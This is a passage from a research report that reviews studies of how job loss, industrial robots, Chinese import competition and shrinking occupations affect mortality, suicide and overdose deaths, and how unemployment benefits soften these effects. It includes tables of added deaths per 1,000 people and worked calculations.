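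Two in five of the added deaths were among partners, so a study of the workers alone would miss them. The increase among partners remained after the team accounted for couples who both lost their jobs in the recession. Widowhood explained little of it, and the team found no effect among partners with dependent children at home. Still, this is one result from one country, and the effect was weaker after mass layoffs than after closures.

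Other countries give a less uniform picture:

- *Sweden.* In all the establishment closures of 1987 and 1988, men's risk of death rose by 44% over the first four years and showed no increase in the longer run. Women's overall risk did not change.
- *Denmark.* Martin Browning and Eskil Heinesen followed deaths after plant closures for up to 20 years. According to Zellers and colleagues, they found more deaths from circulatory disease, suicide, traffic accidents, alcohol and mental illness, but no significant rise in deaths from cancer as a whole.
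- *The Netherlands.* Bloemen, Hochguertel and Zweerink (2015), in *Job Loss, Firm-Level Heterogeneity and Mortality*, used administrative records and, as Zellers and colleagues report, also found higher mortality, with stress as a probable link.
- *Brazil.* Amorim, Britto and colleagues (2025), in *Job Loss, Unemployment Insurance, and Health*, studied layoffs of more than a third of a firm's staff from 2006 to 2014. Men's risk of death rose by 54% in the first year and by 23% on average.

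Zellers and colleagues summarise the field as showing that job loss is followed by a 10% to 20% increase in mortality for up to 20 years. That is a fair middle value, but it omits the lack of a long-run effect in Sweden. It also omits a 2007 Finnish study by Pekka Martikainen and colleagues, which Sullivan and von Wachter cite as finding no excess mortality after workplace closures and downsizing.

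The table shows added deaths per 1,000 displaced people a year, calculated from the relative risks in four of these studies. The figure for Zellers and colleagues is a rough calculation from the share of their sample who died.

| Study | Displaced people | Follow-up | Added risk | Added deaths per 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and von Wachter | Pennsylvania men | to 2006 | 17% | 1.2 |
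| Gathmann and colleagues | Finnish men with partners | 20 years | 12% | 0.35, plus 0.2 among partners |
| Zellers and colleagues | Finnish men and women | to 2020 | 9% | about 0.5 |
| Amorim and colleagues | Brazilian men | up to 8 years | 23% | 0.24 |

Brazil has the largest relative risk and the smallest absolute risk, because the workers were about 30 years old on average and few people die at that age. Brenner's later figure, converted in the same way, is 31 deaths per 1,000 unemployed people a year, about 25 times the highest number in the table. Applying Sullivan and von Wachter's estimate for the worst years to the death rate of working-age Americans, 4 per 1,000 a year, gives 2 to 4 added deaths per 1,000, still far below Brenner's figure.

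Estimates of lost years of life differ even more. In the Finnish study, Gathmann's team calculates that displaced men who died lost about 21 years each, and states that 1,000 displaced men lose a total of 1,451 years of life. But 69 deaths times 21 years is 1,449, so the total must be for 10,000 men. That is less than two months per man, compared with 1.0 to 1.5 years in Sullivan and von Wachter's Pennsylvania study. Much of the gap arises because the Finnish estimate stops after twenty years, when the youngest men were about 40 and the oldest about 70, whereas the Pennsylvania estimate extends the added risk into old age, when most people die.

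### Women, and the part played by money

Mortality after job loss rose more among men than among women in nearly all of these studies. Gathmann's team found no effect on women who lost their jobs or on their husbands. Displaced women died slightly less often than other women in the first three years, but the difference could have been due to chance. Amorim and colleagues also found no increase among women. Zellers and colleagues found a smaller increase among women than among men. Sullivan and von Wachter could not study women because too few had held one job through the 1970s.

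The Finnish women lost about the same proportion of their earnings as the men, so the idea that less money means worse health does not fit them well. It fits the Pennsylvania men better, because those who lost more earnings had larger increases in mortality, as did whole groups whose industry or employer made a large loss likely. Sullivan and von Wachter calculate that lower earnings could explain 50% to 75% of the long-run effect, but they do not claim to have shown this, since depression after a layoff, for example, could reduce both a man's earnings and his chance of survival. In Finland, family resources accounted for at most a quarter of the added deaths among men.

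Health insurance may also help explain why the early effect was larger in Pennsylvania than in Finland, because many American workers lose their cover along with the job, while Finns keep theirs. But Brazil has universal public health care, and its first-year effect was as large as the lower end of the American range. Amorim and colleagues estimate that the loss of private insurance explained only 3% to 8% of the rise in men's public hospital admissions.

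In the Finnish data, displaced workers died more often from accidents, violence, alcohol and suicide from the start, but died more often from cancer and coronary heart disease only in the longer follow-ups. By 2020 their risk of dying from lung cancer was 21% higher, as was their risk of dying from chronic obstructive lung disease, which suggests that some of them had smoked more after losing their jobs.

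### Suicide after displacement

Maczulskij found that displaced workers in Finland were 38% more likely than others to die by suicide in the years to 2000, and 18% more likely over the whole period to 2020. For alcohol-related deaths, the increase was 73% to 2000 and 23% to 2020. Gathmann's team combined suicide with alcohol-related deaths and found a 22% increase among displaced men over twenty years.

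The Swedish closures had a larger early effect, with suicides roughly doubling among both men and women in the first four years. *Job loss is bad for your health* (Eliason and Storrie, 2009) followed people from the same closures for twelve years and found more hospital admissions for self-harm among men but not among women, and more admissions for alcohol-related conditions among both. A later Swedish analysis, *Alcohol-related morbidity and mortality following involuntary job loss* (2015), confirmed the alcohol finding but with more conservative estimates. *Mortality morbidity and occupational decline*, a study mainly of workers in shrinking occupations, found that the Danish closures also led to more hospital treatment for mental and alcohol-related illness.

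Among the 1.5 million displaced Americans in the example at the start of this report, the ordinary working-age suicide risk of 0.2 per 1,000 a year implies about 300 deaths a year. The 38% increase found in Finland would add about 114 a year for a decade, and a doubling would add 300 a year for about four years. Brenner's later figure for the same number of people was 1,200. On the Finnish estimates, suicide would account for about one in nine of the added deaths among the displaced workers in the first decade, but it would still be a serious harm because those who die by suicide are often young.

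### Unemployed people in general

Most published figures on unemployment and suicide come from a different kind of study, which compares unemployed people with employed people regardless of why they are out of work. *Widening the knowledge of non-employment as a risk factor for suicide* (Øien-Ødegaard, Hauge and colleagues, 2023) did this with Norwegian registers for 2004 to 2014. It covered about 2.1 million people aged 19 to 58, of whom 2,039 died by suicide, and grouped them by how long they had been receiving benefits. It reports odds ratios, which are almost the same as relative risks for an event this rare. Intervals are in brackets.

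| Time on benefits | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed 0–3 months | 1.79 (1.20–2.67) | 1.86 (0.77–4.49) |
| Unemployed 3–6 months | 1.88 (1.24–2.84) | 1.14 (0.37–3.56) |
| Unemployed 6–12 months | 1.94 (1.30–2.89) | 2.51 (1.24–5.08) |
| Unemployed 12–18 months | 2.38 (1.43–3.96) | 0.56 (0.08–4.01) |
| Unemployed 18–24 months | 0.76 (0.36–1.61) | 1.61 (0.60–4.32) |
| Out of work through ill health, first year | 5.54 (4.61–6.63) | 8.49 (6.54–11.04) |
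| Out of work through ill health, second year | 8.02 (6.34–10.15) | 12.14 (8.70–16.95) |

For men, the risk seems to rise with the length of unemployment up to 18 months, but the intervals overlap so much that the trend may be due to chance. The drop after 18 months probably doesn't mean that men recover, since those in poor health may by then have moved to health benefits and no longer count as unemployed.

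The last two rows show how much selection can affect the figures. People on health-related benefits have not lost their jobs to a closure, and many are seriously ill. Øien-Ødegaard and colleagues think illness likely explains at least part of the rise in their risk with time. Some people who are officially just unemployed are ill too. If one unemployed man in six were in as poor health as a man in his first year of health benefits, the other five had the same risk as employed men, and losing a job did no harm, the odds ratio for unemployed men would be 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 5.54, or about 1.76. That is almost exactly the figure for the first three months of unemployment. The true share is unknown, but the study adjusted only for education, marital status, age and length of observation, so it cannot rule this explanation out.

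Finnish researchers have measured the selection more directly. Junna, Moustgaard and Martikainen (2021) explain in *Unemployment from stable, downsized and closed workplaces and alcohol-related mortality* that the more of its staff a workplace cuts, the less workers' own characteristics affect who loses a job. Selection should therefore be strongest among people unemployed from stable workplaces and weakest after closures. *The association between unemployment and mortality* (2020) applies the same reasoning to 275,738 Finns aged 25 to 63, all compared with people who had not been unemployed.

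Among women, the hazard ratio for deaths related to alcohol and drugs was 3.01 after unemployment from a stable workplace, 2.39 from a downsized one and 1.47 from a closed one. If the last figure is closest to the true effect, more than three-quarters of the excess among women from stable workplaces reflects characteristics they already had. That share may be somewhat too high, since a woman who lost her job along with all her colleagues may also have felt less shame or found work sooner. The link with deaths from psychiatric conditions and self-harm appeared among people from stable workplaces, which is hard to reconcile with the Swedish and Finnish findings on suicide after closures. Deaths from coronary heart disease and other physical illnesses were lower among people unemployed after a closure, so time out of work may improve some people's health.

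If the harm comes mainly from long unemployment, displacement studies understate the risk for people who stay out of work, because they average over everyone whose plant closed, including many who were soon back at work. Øien-Ødegaard and colleagues cite an American study by Timothy Classen and Richard Dunn, who found no significant increase in suicide among people unemployed for less than five weeks but a higher risk at 15 to 26 weeks. The suicide ratios of about 1.4 after displacement in Finland and about 1.9 for unemployed men in Norway could therefore both be accurate for their own groups. Applying the Norwegian ratio to all displaced workers would still overestimate the number of suicides.

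### What the pooled studies add

Milner, Page and LaMontagne (2013), in *Long-Term Unemployment and Suicide*, found 16 studies that measured how long people had been unemployed and pooled six that followed people over time. The relative risk of suicide was 1.70 overall (interval 1.22 to 2.18). It was highest, at 2.50, within five years of unemployment, and was 1.21 in studies of the period 12 to 16 years after it. The lower risk in later years matches the decline after displacement, but the pooled studies mostly compare unemployed people with employed people, so the selection problem applies to them too.

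*Employment and working conditions and risk of suicidal behaviors* (2026), a newer review, addresses the question more directly. It covers 27 longitudinal studies from 1995 to 2024 and pools 14 of them. Job loss had a relative risk of suicide of 2.27, with an interval of 1.12 to 4.61. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate, the highest grade they gave to any working condition. For 1.5 million displaced Americans, the central estimate implies 380 additional deaths a year, and the interval implies a range of 36 to about 1,080.

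The same review estimates, with low certainty, a relative risk of 1.64 (interval 1.36 to 1.96) for job insecurity, meaning the fear of losing one's current job. If that association is even partly causal, job insecurity could account for more deaths than job loss, because many more people fear for their jobs than lose them. Displacement studies would not detect this effect, since people who fear for their jobs but keep them are in the comparison group.

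Picchio and Ubaldi (2022), in *Unemployment and Health*, reach a more sceptical conclusion. They collected results from 65 articles published between 1990 and 2021, on outcomes such as self-rated health, depression, life satisfaction and hospital visits, but had no category for deaths. Of the 327 results, 189 showed a significant harm from unemployment, 136 showed no significant effect and two showed a benefit.

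Because the studies used such different scales, Picchio and Ubaldi converted each result into a partial correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely unemployment and health move together once other factors are held constant:

r = t / √(t² + df)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and df is roughly the number of observations. The average correlation was −0.033, weaker than the 0.07 at which a common rule of thumb in economics starts calling a correlation "small". The average was strongest for mental health, at −0.048, and weakest for physical health, at −0.019.

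Picchio and Ubaldi also looked for publication bias, which arises when journals prefer statistically significant results or researchers do not submit the others. Without it, small and imprecise studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average, but in this literature they lean strongly towards harm. Picchio and Ubaldi traced the bias to studies that compare changes over time between groups or use an outside event to isolate the effect of unemployment. This is a concern because economists trust these methods most, and displacement research relies on similar ones. Among studies that dealt with selection and reverse causation, the estimated effect on health was closer to zero.

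This is good evidence that ordinary unemployment harms health less, on average, than simple comparisons suggest. But it cannot show that the effect on mortality is trivial, because a partial correlation is a poor measure of the size of a rare harm. In one version of their analysis, Sullivan and von Wachter estimate that displacement adds 0.0012 to a man's yearly chance of death (standard error 0.00026, 553,167 observations). That effect may shorten a man's life by more than a year, yet its t-statistic of 4.6 converts to a partial correlation of only 0.006, about a fifth of the average that Picchio and Ubaldi already call small.

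### How the displaced can die sooner while fewer people die

Sullivan and von Wachter see no conflict between their results and Ruhm's finding that death rates fall in recessions. Displaced workers with long service are a small part of the population. Most people in a recession keep their jobs, lose little lifetime income and may gain some free time, whereas the displaced men lost a great deal of income and after a few years were working as much as before. The free time that unemployment brings may not improve health much either. Sullivan and von Wachter cite a time-use study by Alan Krueger and Andreas Mueller in which unemployed people slept more but spent most of their extra leisure watching television and did not exercise more.

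Total deaths can fall in a recession even if people who lose their jobs become more likely to die, because they are a small share of the population. Consider a region of a million people with 8,000 deaths a year, 72.5% of them among people over 65. If a recession raised unemployment by 4.6 points, the typical rise in the Great Recession, deaths would fall by 2.3%, or 184 a year, at the 0.5% per point that Finkelstein and colleagues found. If 20,000 people lost long-held jobs and their annual risk of death, normally 4 in 1,000, rose by 75% in the first year, the middle of the Pennsylvania range, about 60 more of them would die that year.

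| Group | People | Usual deaths a year | Change in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers | 20,000 | 80 | 60 more |
| Over 65 | 130,000 | 5,800 | 136 fewer |
| Everyone else | 850,000 | 2,120 | 108 fewer |
| Whole region | 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 184 fewer |

The first row comes from Sullivan and von Wachter, and the second from the finding that older people accounted for about 74% of the averted deaths. The third row is the remainder needed to reach the total. It requires a 5% fall in deaths among younger people who were not displaced, well above the 2.3% fall among older people. If displaced workers' risk of death instead rose by 20%, as Gathmann's team found over five years, they would have 16 more deaths, and deaths in the third group would need to fall by only 3%. Either way, a large increase in risk for displaced workers has little effect on the regional total, because they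 normally account for one death in a hundred.

Area studies can also miss harm that comes late. Ruhm's method relates deaths to unemployment in the same year, while much of the harm that Sullivan and von Wachter describe comes decades later. If each of the 20,000 displaced workers loses 1.0 to 1.5 years of life, the total loss is 20,000 to 30,000 years. If the region's lower death rate lasts ten years, it prevents 1,840 deaths, which adds about 18,400 years of life at the 10 years per averted death that this report assumed for mostly older people. The recession then takes away more years of life than it adds, even though the death rate is lower throughout those ten years. The Finnish estimate of less than two months lost per man gives a total loss of only about 2,900 years, in which case the recession adds more years than it takes away. Area studies cannot settle which estimate is right,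 because that depends on how the displaced workers fare in old age, long after the recession has stopped affecting regional statistics.

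## Robots, trade and declining occupations

Most of the displaced workers described so far lost their jobs in a slump, and many could hope to find similar work when it ended. If AI takes over an occupation, that work may never come back. Researchers have studied such lasting losses in places where factories installed robots or lost business to Chinese imports, and in occupations that shrank over decades.

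### Robots in American counties

The number of industrial robots in the United States grew fourfold between 1993 and 2007. In *Death by Robots?*, O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani (2022) tested whether death rates rose more in the places most exposed to robots.

A plain comparison of places with many and few robots would mislead. A struggling firm may automate to cut costs, and death rates in a town full of struggling firms may rise anyway. The team therefore used a measure that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built from robot adoption in Europe. They took the number of robots that European firms added in each industry and assigned them to American labour markets according to where people worked before the robots arrived:

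exposure(c) = sum over industries of [share of c's workers in the industry] × [robots added per 1,000 workers in that industry in Europe]

If European car makers added 10 robots per 1,000 workers and no other industry added any, an American area with a fifth of its workers in car plants would have an exposure of 2, and an area without car plants would have an exposure of 0. European companies did not buy robots because of local conditions in America, so the measure reflects technological progress and leaves out local reasons for automating. O'Brien (2023), in *Opioid Crisis and Labor Markets*, reports an average exposure of 2.03 robots per 1,000 workers and a median of 1.53.

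The team then compared exposure with changes in county death rates by age and sex, adjusting for region and for each county's initial population, economy and mix of industries. Among people aged 45 to 54, each added robot per 1,000 workers led to about 8 more deaths a year per 100,000 men and 4 more per 100,000 women, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. In the mid-2000s, roughly 540 per 100,000 American men and 320 per 100,000 American women of that age died each year, so the increase is about 1.5% for men and slightly less for women.

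Deaths from drug overdose, suicide, homicide and cardiovascular disease all rose, though not in every age group or in both sexes. *Economic Opportunity, Drug Overdose Mortality, and Disability*, an earlier version of the work by Venkataramani, Bair and O'Brien, found that overdose deaths rose among both men and women, especially in the quarter of counties with the most manufacturing. The suicide result was strongest in those counties, where suicides rose significantly among men aged 30 to 54.

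Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, found no significant effect of robots on suicide in American commuting zones from 2005 to 2011. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure, or 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers, raised deaths from drugs and alcohol by 10.5% and the number of days on which people reported poor mental health by 14.9%. The study period includes the Great Recession, which could obscure a modest effect on suicide. Still, two teams agree on drug deaths and disagree on suicide, so the suicide result is less secure.

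Car makers installed more robots than any other industry, so the places most exposed to robots were largely places that made cars. Foreign competition and the movement of plants to Mexico hurt the same towns in the same years, which makes the effect of robots hard to isolate. The controls for each county's industries remove some of their influence, but probably not all.

*Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* (Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues, 2019) compared counties where an assembly plant closed between 1999 and 2016 with counties whose plants stayed open. Five years after a closure, the affected counties had 8.6 more opioid overdose deaths per 100,000 working-age adults, an increase of 85%. The increase was largest among white men.

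### Safer workplaces, and robots in other countries

Robots also take over dangerous work. Gihleb's team used injury records from about 80,000 American workplaces a year, mostly in hazardous industries. A one standard deviation increase in robot exposure lowered the injury rate by about 1.2 cases a year per 100 full-time workers (interval 0.53 to 1.8), and by 1.75 in manufacturing. They estimate that the robots added between 2005 and 2011 saved $1.69 billion a year in injury costs.

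Few of those injuries would have been fatal. About 5,000 people a year die of injuries at work in American private industry, so preventing a tenth of those deaths would save 500 lives a year. For each added robot per 1,000 workers, the increase of 8 deaths per 100,000 men and 4 per 100,000 women comes to about 2,600 deaths a year among the 44 million Americans aged 45 to 54. If that estimate is right, safer workplaces offset only a small part of that increase.

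The benefits may extend beyond injuries. Gihleb and colleagues cite Gunadi and Ryu, who found that 10% more robots per 1,000 workers was associated with a roughly 10% fall in the share of low-skilled Americans who reported poor health. Both findings concern physical health, which can improve even as drug deaths rise.

Gihleb's team followed the same individuals over time in Germany, which has more robots per worker than the United States. Because people choose their jobs, the team assigned each person the robot exposure of the occupation they had trained for when young. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure reduced physically demanding work by 4% and disability by 5%, with no significant effect on mental health or life satisfaction. Abeliansky and Beulmann used similar German data with a different method but found worse mental health.

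German firms may have cut jobs in a less harmful way. Gihleb's team cite Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, who found that growth in services offset the loss of German factory jobs. Many workers exposed to robots stayed with their employer and retrained, and manufacturing shrank mainly because fewer young people entered it. If that explains the difference between the countries, the harm comes at least as much from how employers and governments handle automation as from the robots. The effect on deaths was also smaller in US states with more generous safety nets.

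*Does robotization affect job quality?*, which covers European regions from 1995 to 2005, found no significant effect of robots on employment. Its main estimate is that each additional robot per 1,000 workers raised the employment rate by 0.4 percentage points, but the interval runs from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of nearly 2. The American estimate, a fall of 0.18 to 0.34 points, is well inside that range, so the European result does not contradict it.

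The results are less favourable in China. *Industrial robots and worker health in China* reports that robot adoption was associated with worse physical and mental health among manufacturing workers aged 20 to 35 and 45 to 60. The effect on objectively measured health was negative for men and positive for women. Neither the German nor the Chinese study measured deaths, so the evidence that robots raise mortality comes from the United States.

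### Trade with China

In October 2000 the US Congress granted China permanent normal trade relations. American tariffs on Chinese goods barely changed, because China already had the low rates that most countries paid. But those rates had needed renewal every year, and without it tariffs would have jumped to much higher levels set largely in 1930. Once that threat was gone, American firms could safely move production to China, and imports grew quickly.

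Pierce and Schott (2020), in *Trade Liberalization and Mortality*, used the size of the threatened jump, which varied a great deal between industries. For each county they calculated:

gap(c) = sum over industries of [share of c's workers in the industry] × [threatened tariff − normal tariff]

Pierce and Schott then compared how death rates changed after 2000 in counties with large and small gaps. As with the robot measure, a county's exposure depends on its earlier mix of industries, not on how well its own firms were doing. The approach assumes that death rates in the counties would otherwise have followed similar paths, and Pierce and Schott found that differences in earlier mortality trends did not drive the results.

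The emphasis of those results changed between versions of the paper. Pierce and Schott (2016) reported higher suicide rates in exposed counties, mainly among white men. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of county exposure was associated with a 4.0% higher suicide rate. The suicide result held up when they controlled for other county characteristics, while the result for accidental poisoning was more sensitive to those controls. A 2018 draft gave suicide and drug overdose equal prominence, and the published 2020 version emphasized a rise in fatal overdoses among white Americans. The suicide effect may well be real, but an assessment should not treat the 4.0% rise as the study's settled finding.

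The 2016 version also found fewer fatal heart attacks in exposed counties, whereas O'Brien's team found that robots raised cardiovascular deaths. Air quality might explain the difference, though this is only a conjecture. Import competition closes factories, which could make the air cleaner, and Finkelstein and colleagues found that air quality improved in areas hit hard by the Great Recession. A factory that replaces its workers with robots keeps running and polluting.

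### Economic distress or drug supply

Many of the added deaths in these American studies were overdoses, and researchers disagree about how much economic decline contributed to them. Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who coined the term "deaths of despair", argue that a long deterioration in the lives of less-educated Americans led more of them to drink heavily, use drugs or die by suicide. Other economists put more weight on the supply of drugs, starting with the introduction of the painkiller OxyContin in 1996.

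A good natural experiment supports the supply explanation. In the 1990s five states required doctors to prescribe drugs such as OxyContin on triplicate forms, and OxyContin's maker marketed it far less aggressively there. Overdose deaths then grew significantly less in those states than elsewhere. Overdose deaths also do not closely follow the local labour market from year to year. Areas and generations with poor job prospects did see more opioid deaths later, but the increase was modest compared with the size of the epidemic.

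Causation could also run from drugs to work, since people can lose their jobs because of addiction. *Prescription opioids and economic hardship in France* reviews the American research and finds mixed results, especially on the direction of causation. The trade and robot studies are less open to this objection than simple correlations, because addiction in Ohio cannot have changed American tariff law or the number of robots in European factories. Pierce and Schott found that their estimates held after they controlled for state laws on opioid availability.

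Economic distress and opioid supply may explain drug deaths in different places. *The Contributions of Socioeconomic and Opioid Supply Factors to Geographic Variation* compares drug deaths among white Americans across counties and finds that economic distress is a key predictor in rural areas, while opioid exposure is a key predictor in cities. *Causes of Excess Deaths in the US Compared With Other High-Income Countries*, published in 2026, still lists both explanations and calls for more research into the rise in drug deaths among young adults.

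Losing a livelihood may also be more likely to end in an overdose where drugs are easy to get. O'Brien reports that automation raised overdose deaths more in areas with more prescription opioids per person. But the earlier version by Venkataramani and colleagues found a larger effect in states with lower rates of opioid prescribing. The pattern could differ between states and smaller areas, but a finding that reversed between versions is weak evidence.

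Even by the robot researchers' estimate, automation accounts for only 12% of the rise in overdose deaths between 1993 and 2007. (Penn LDI's summary gives this as a 12% increase in overdose deaths, which is a smaller claim because the overdose death rate more than doubled over those years.) The estimate also depends on the drugs in circulation then. Fentanyl, a far more potent opioid, has spread since 2013, so the same economic shock could now lead to more overdoses in the United States, though it would probably lead to fewer in a country with few illegal opioids.

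### Occupations that shrank in Sweden

In *Mortality morbidity and occupational decline*, which appeared in its final form in 2026, Sofia Hernnäs studied whether people in Sweden who worked in 1985 in an occupation that later shrank were more likely to die over the next thirty years. Over that period, Sweden had strong unions, cheap health care, public programmes to move workers into new jobs, and no opioid epidemic on the American scale.

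Measuring which Swedish occupations shrank was harder than it sounds. In the 1990s Sweden replaced about 1,400 occupational categories with 355, partly because some of the old occupations had dwindled. Shrinking occupations were therefore more likely to end up merged with others, which hid their decline. Hernnäs avoided the problem by using American data:

1. *Matching.* She and her colleagues matched the Swedish job titles of 1985 by hand to 401 American occupations. The matches covered 91% of Swedish workers.
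2. *Defining decline.* An occupation counted as declining if its American employment fell by more than 25% between 1984 and 2016.
3. *Isolating surprises.* American officials published forecasts of each occupation's growth in 1986. Hernnäs controlled for these forecasts and for earlier Swedish trends, so that the comparison depends on declines that people could not easily have foreseen.
4. *Comparing deaths.* She compared workers in declining occupations with others of the same age, sex, education, earnings and broad type of work, and allowed for how dangerous each occupation had been between 1961 and 1985.

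The main sample contains 875,101 people who were 25 to 36 years old in 1985, of whom 5.8% had died by the end of 2015. Having an occupation that declined in the United States raised the risk of death by 0.32 percentage points, or about 6% of the average. But some of these occupations did not decline in Sweden. An occupation's decline in the United States made its decline in Sweden 30 percentage points more likely, so the effect on workers whose occupation declined in both countries is roughly 0.32 divided by 0.30, or 1.08 points using unrounded figures. That is 19% of the average, which gives the published range of 6% to 19%. The 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.6 points for the lower estimate and from 0.2 to 2.0 points for the higher one.

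The result is more credible because workers who held the same occupations in 1960 did not have higher death rates before the decline began. If anything, the men had lower death rates than other men. The estimates also changed little when Hernnäs compared siblings, although that comparison used only about a tenth of the sample. People over 36 in 1985 showed little effect, perhaps because many retired before most of the jobs disappeared.

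Women in declining occupations were 0.20 percentage points more likely to die from alcohol, drugs or suicide than other women, a 38% increase on the average risk of 0.52%. All three causes contributed. The same estimate for men was close to zero, though the difference between the estimates for men and women was not statistically significant. Men's risk of dying from cardiovascular disease was about 7% higher, a result on the edge of statistical significance. The result for women is still striking, because the studies of plant closures mostly found that women who lost their jobs did not die sooner.

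The risk of death rose most for workers in the lowest-paid third of each occupation. It rose by 16% of the average in the simple comparison, though that estimate is imprecise, and by 33% among those whose occupation declined in both countries. Hernnäs suggests that better-paid workers in a shrinking occupation can move to another one more easily.

### Small losses of pay, more deaths

Per-Anders Edin and colleagues, including Hernnäs, had already used the same design to study pay. They found that workers in declining occupations lost only 2% to 5% of average earnings over 28 years, and their employment fell by an even smaller percentage. The lowest-paid third lost about a tenth of their earnings.

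Sullivan and von Wachter found that displaced men in Pennsylvania earned about 15% less eleven years after losing their jobs and had a 10% to 15% higher risk of death in later years. The Swedish workers lost perhaps a quarter as much pay, yet their mortality rose by about half as much. Hernnäs also cites a study of Swedish lottery winners, which found that winning money did not lower mortality. Losing pay may harm health more than a windfall improves it, but lost income is unlikely to explain the whole rise in mortality.

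Uneven losses may be part of the explanation. An average loss of 2% to 5% can mean no loss for most workers and a serious one for a few, and the lowest-paid third had both the largest pay losses and the largest rise in mortality. People may also suffer while still employed, because their skills are valued less, their job feels insecure or their trade has lost status.

Hernnäs divided the gap in deaths according to whether people had a job in the previous year. About 65% of the gap came from higher death rates among people who were still employed. Another 25% came from the greater chance of being out of work in a declining occupation, and the remaining 10% from the higher risk of death that came with being out of work there.

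That split is weaker evidence than it looks, because it divides the raw gap of 1.63 points, which is five times the adjusted estimate of 0.32. Men made up about three-quarters of the workers in declining occupations and about half of the others, and men die younger whether or not their occupation is shrinking. The raw gap among employed people therefore includes deaths unrelated to occupational decline. The small adjusted effect on employment is more reliable evidence, and it makes it unlikely that job loss accounts for most of the added deaths.

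Mortality was also higher among Norwegians in more routine occupations. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Skirbekk (2021), in *Technology-induced job loss risk, disability and all-cause mortality in Norway*, scored occupations by how routine their tasks were, because routine work is easier to automate or move abroad. They followed about 790,000 people who had jobs in 2003. By 2019, mortality was 6.7% higher among men and 5.5% higher among women in occupations one standard deviation more routine than average. The share still in work in 2018 was only about 2 percentage points lower.

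However, the score measures the nature of the work, not what later happened to it. Routine jobs may themselves be bad for health, and Bratsberg and colleagues, unlike Hernnäs, did not adjust for earlier mortality in each occupation. Comparing brothers gave the same estimate for men, which rules out differences in family background but not in the jobs. When the team used an index of how easily machine learning could automate each occupation, the results for men were similar, but the employment and health effects for women largely disappeared.

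### From a declining place to a price per lost job

All these estimates are for people who lived in an exposed place or had worked in an exposed occupation, including the many who never lost a job. The table converts the estimates to added deaths per 1,000 such people per year.

| Study | People counted | Added deaths per 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Men aged 45–54, one more robot per 1,000 workers | 0.08 |
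| O'Brien and colleagues | Women aged 45–54, the same | 0.04 |
| Hernnäs | Workers whose occupation declined in the US | 0.11 |
| Hernnäs | Workers whose occupation declined in both countries | 0.36 |
| Bratsberg and colleagues | Men in an occupation one standard deviation more routine | 0.15 |
| Bratsberg and colleagues | Women, the same | 0.08 |

Converting any of these estimates into deaths per lost job requires dividing by the number of jobs lost. Economists usually take that number from Acemoglu and Restrepo. *You have been terminated* reports their estimate that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowers the share of people in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points, or 180 to 340 jobs per 100,000 people. If people aged 45 to 54 lost jobs at that rate, their 6 added deaths per 100,000 would equal 18 to 33 deaths per 1,000 lost jobs each year. Brenner's 31 falls within that range.

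A national calculation gives a much lower figure of 3.5 to 6.6 added deaths per 1,000 jobs lost. It divides the 2,600 added deaths by the same research's estimate of 400,000 to 750,000 jobs lost to robots, which corresponds to an increase of about one robot per 1,000 workers. However, it compares deaths in one age group with jobs lost by workers of all ages. The highest estimate from following displaced workers was 1.2 per 1,000.

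The estimates of deaths per job lost to robots are probably so high because most of the people who died had not lost one of the jobs counted. The denominator of 400,000 to 750,000 jobs is a net fall in employment, so it leaves out people who lost a job and found a worse one. Each additional robot per 1,000 workers also lowered wages by 0.25% to 0.5%, which affected people who stayed in work. Venkataramani and colleagues estimate that automation explained 22% of the rise in applications for one federal disability programme between 2000 and 2007, and 12% of the rise for another. Most of the extra applicants did not qualify.

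The same problem arises with declining occupations. Among 1,000 Swedish workers whose occupation shrinks by a quarter in both countries, Hernnäs's higher estimate implies about 11 added deaths over thirty years. Dividing by the 250 jobs that disappeared gives 1.4 deaths per 1,000 lost jobs a year. But occupations often shrink because older workers retire and nobody replaces them. If only 50 of the 1,000 were forced out, the same 11 deaths come to 7 per 1,000 workers forced out a year, which is five times as high.

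## How unemployment benefits change the effect

Each estimate of deaths per lost job comes from a particular country and period, with its own system of support for unemployed people. If that support affects how many people die, an estimate from Finland in the 1990s may not hold in Ohio in the 2030s. The United States is a good place to test this because benefits differ between states. Unemployment insurance there replaces about half of a worker's lost wages, usually for up to 26 weeks, and each state caps the weekly payment. In 2010 the cap was $200 in Alabama and $721 in Massachusetts.

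### The quarter after a mass layoff

Hill, Regmi and Swensen (2026), in *The Mitigating Effects of Unemployment Insurance on Short-Run Mortality*, tested whether a higher cap reduces suicides after mass layoffs. They used quarterly deaths among people aged 25 to 54 in 3,071 counties from 1995 to 2010. A mass layoff meant that at least 50 people from one private workplace claimed benefits within five weeks. They measured generosity by the cap because the amount a state actually pays out rises when its economy worsens. In simplified form, their regression is:

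S(c,t) = d·L(c,t−1) + m·B(s,t)·L(c,t−1) + k·B(s,t) + constants + controls + error

Here S(c,t) is the suicide rate per 100,000 in county c and quarter t. L is 1 if the county had a mass layoff in the previous quarter and 0 otherwise, and B is the state's weekly benefit cap in hundreds of dollars. The estimates are 0.23 for d and −0.06 for m, both statistically significant. Each extra $100 on the cap therefore offsets 0.06/0.23, or about 26%, of the rise in suicides after a mass layoff.

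The 0.23 rise, which Hill and colleagues describe as 6% of the average rate of 3.8 per quarter, applies to a county where the cap is zero. No state has a cap of zero. At the average cap of $354, the rise is 0.23 − 0.06 × 3.54, or about 0.02. The table extends the calculation to other caps. Its last column uses the average number of layoffs in counties that had any, 113 per 100,000 residents.

| Weekly cap | Change in suicides per 100,000 that quarter | Percentage change | Added suicides per 1,000 people laid off |
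|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.23 | +6% | 0.9 |
| $200 (Alabama, 2010) | +0.11 | +3% | 0.4 |
| $354 (average) | +0.02 | +0.5% | 0.07 |
| $721 (Massachusetts, 2010) | −0.20 | −5% | below zero |

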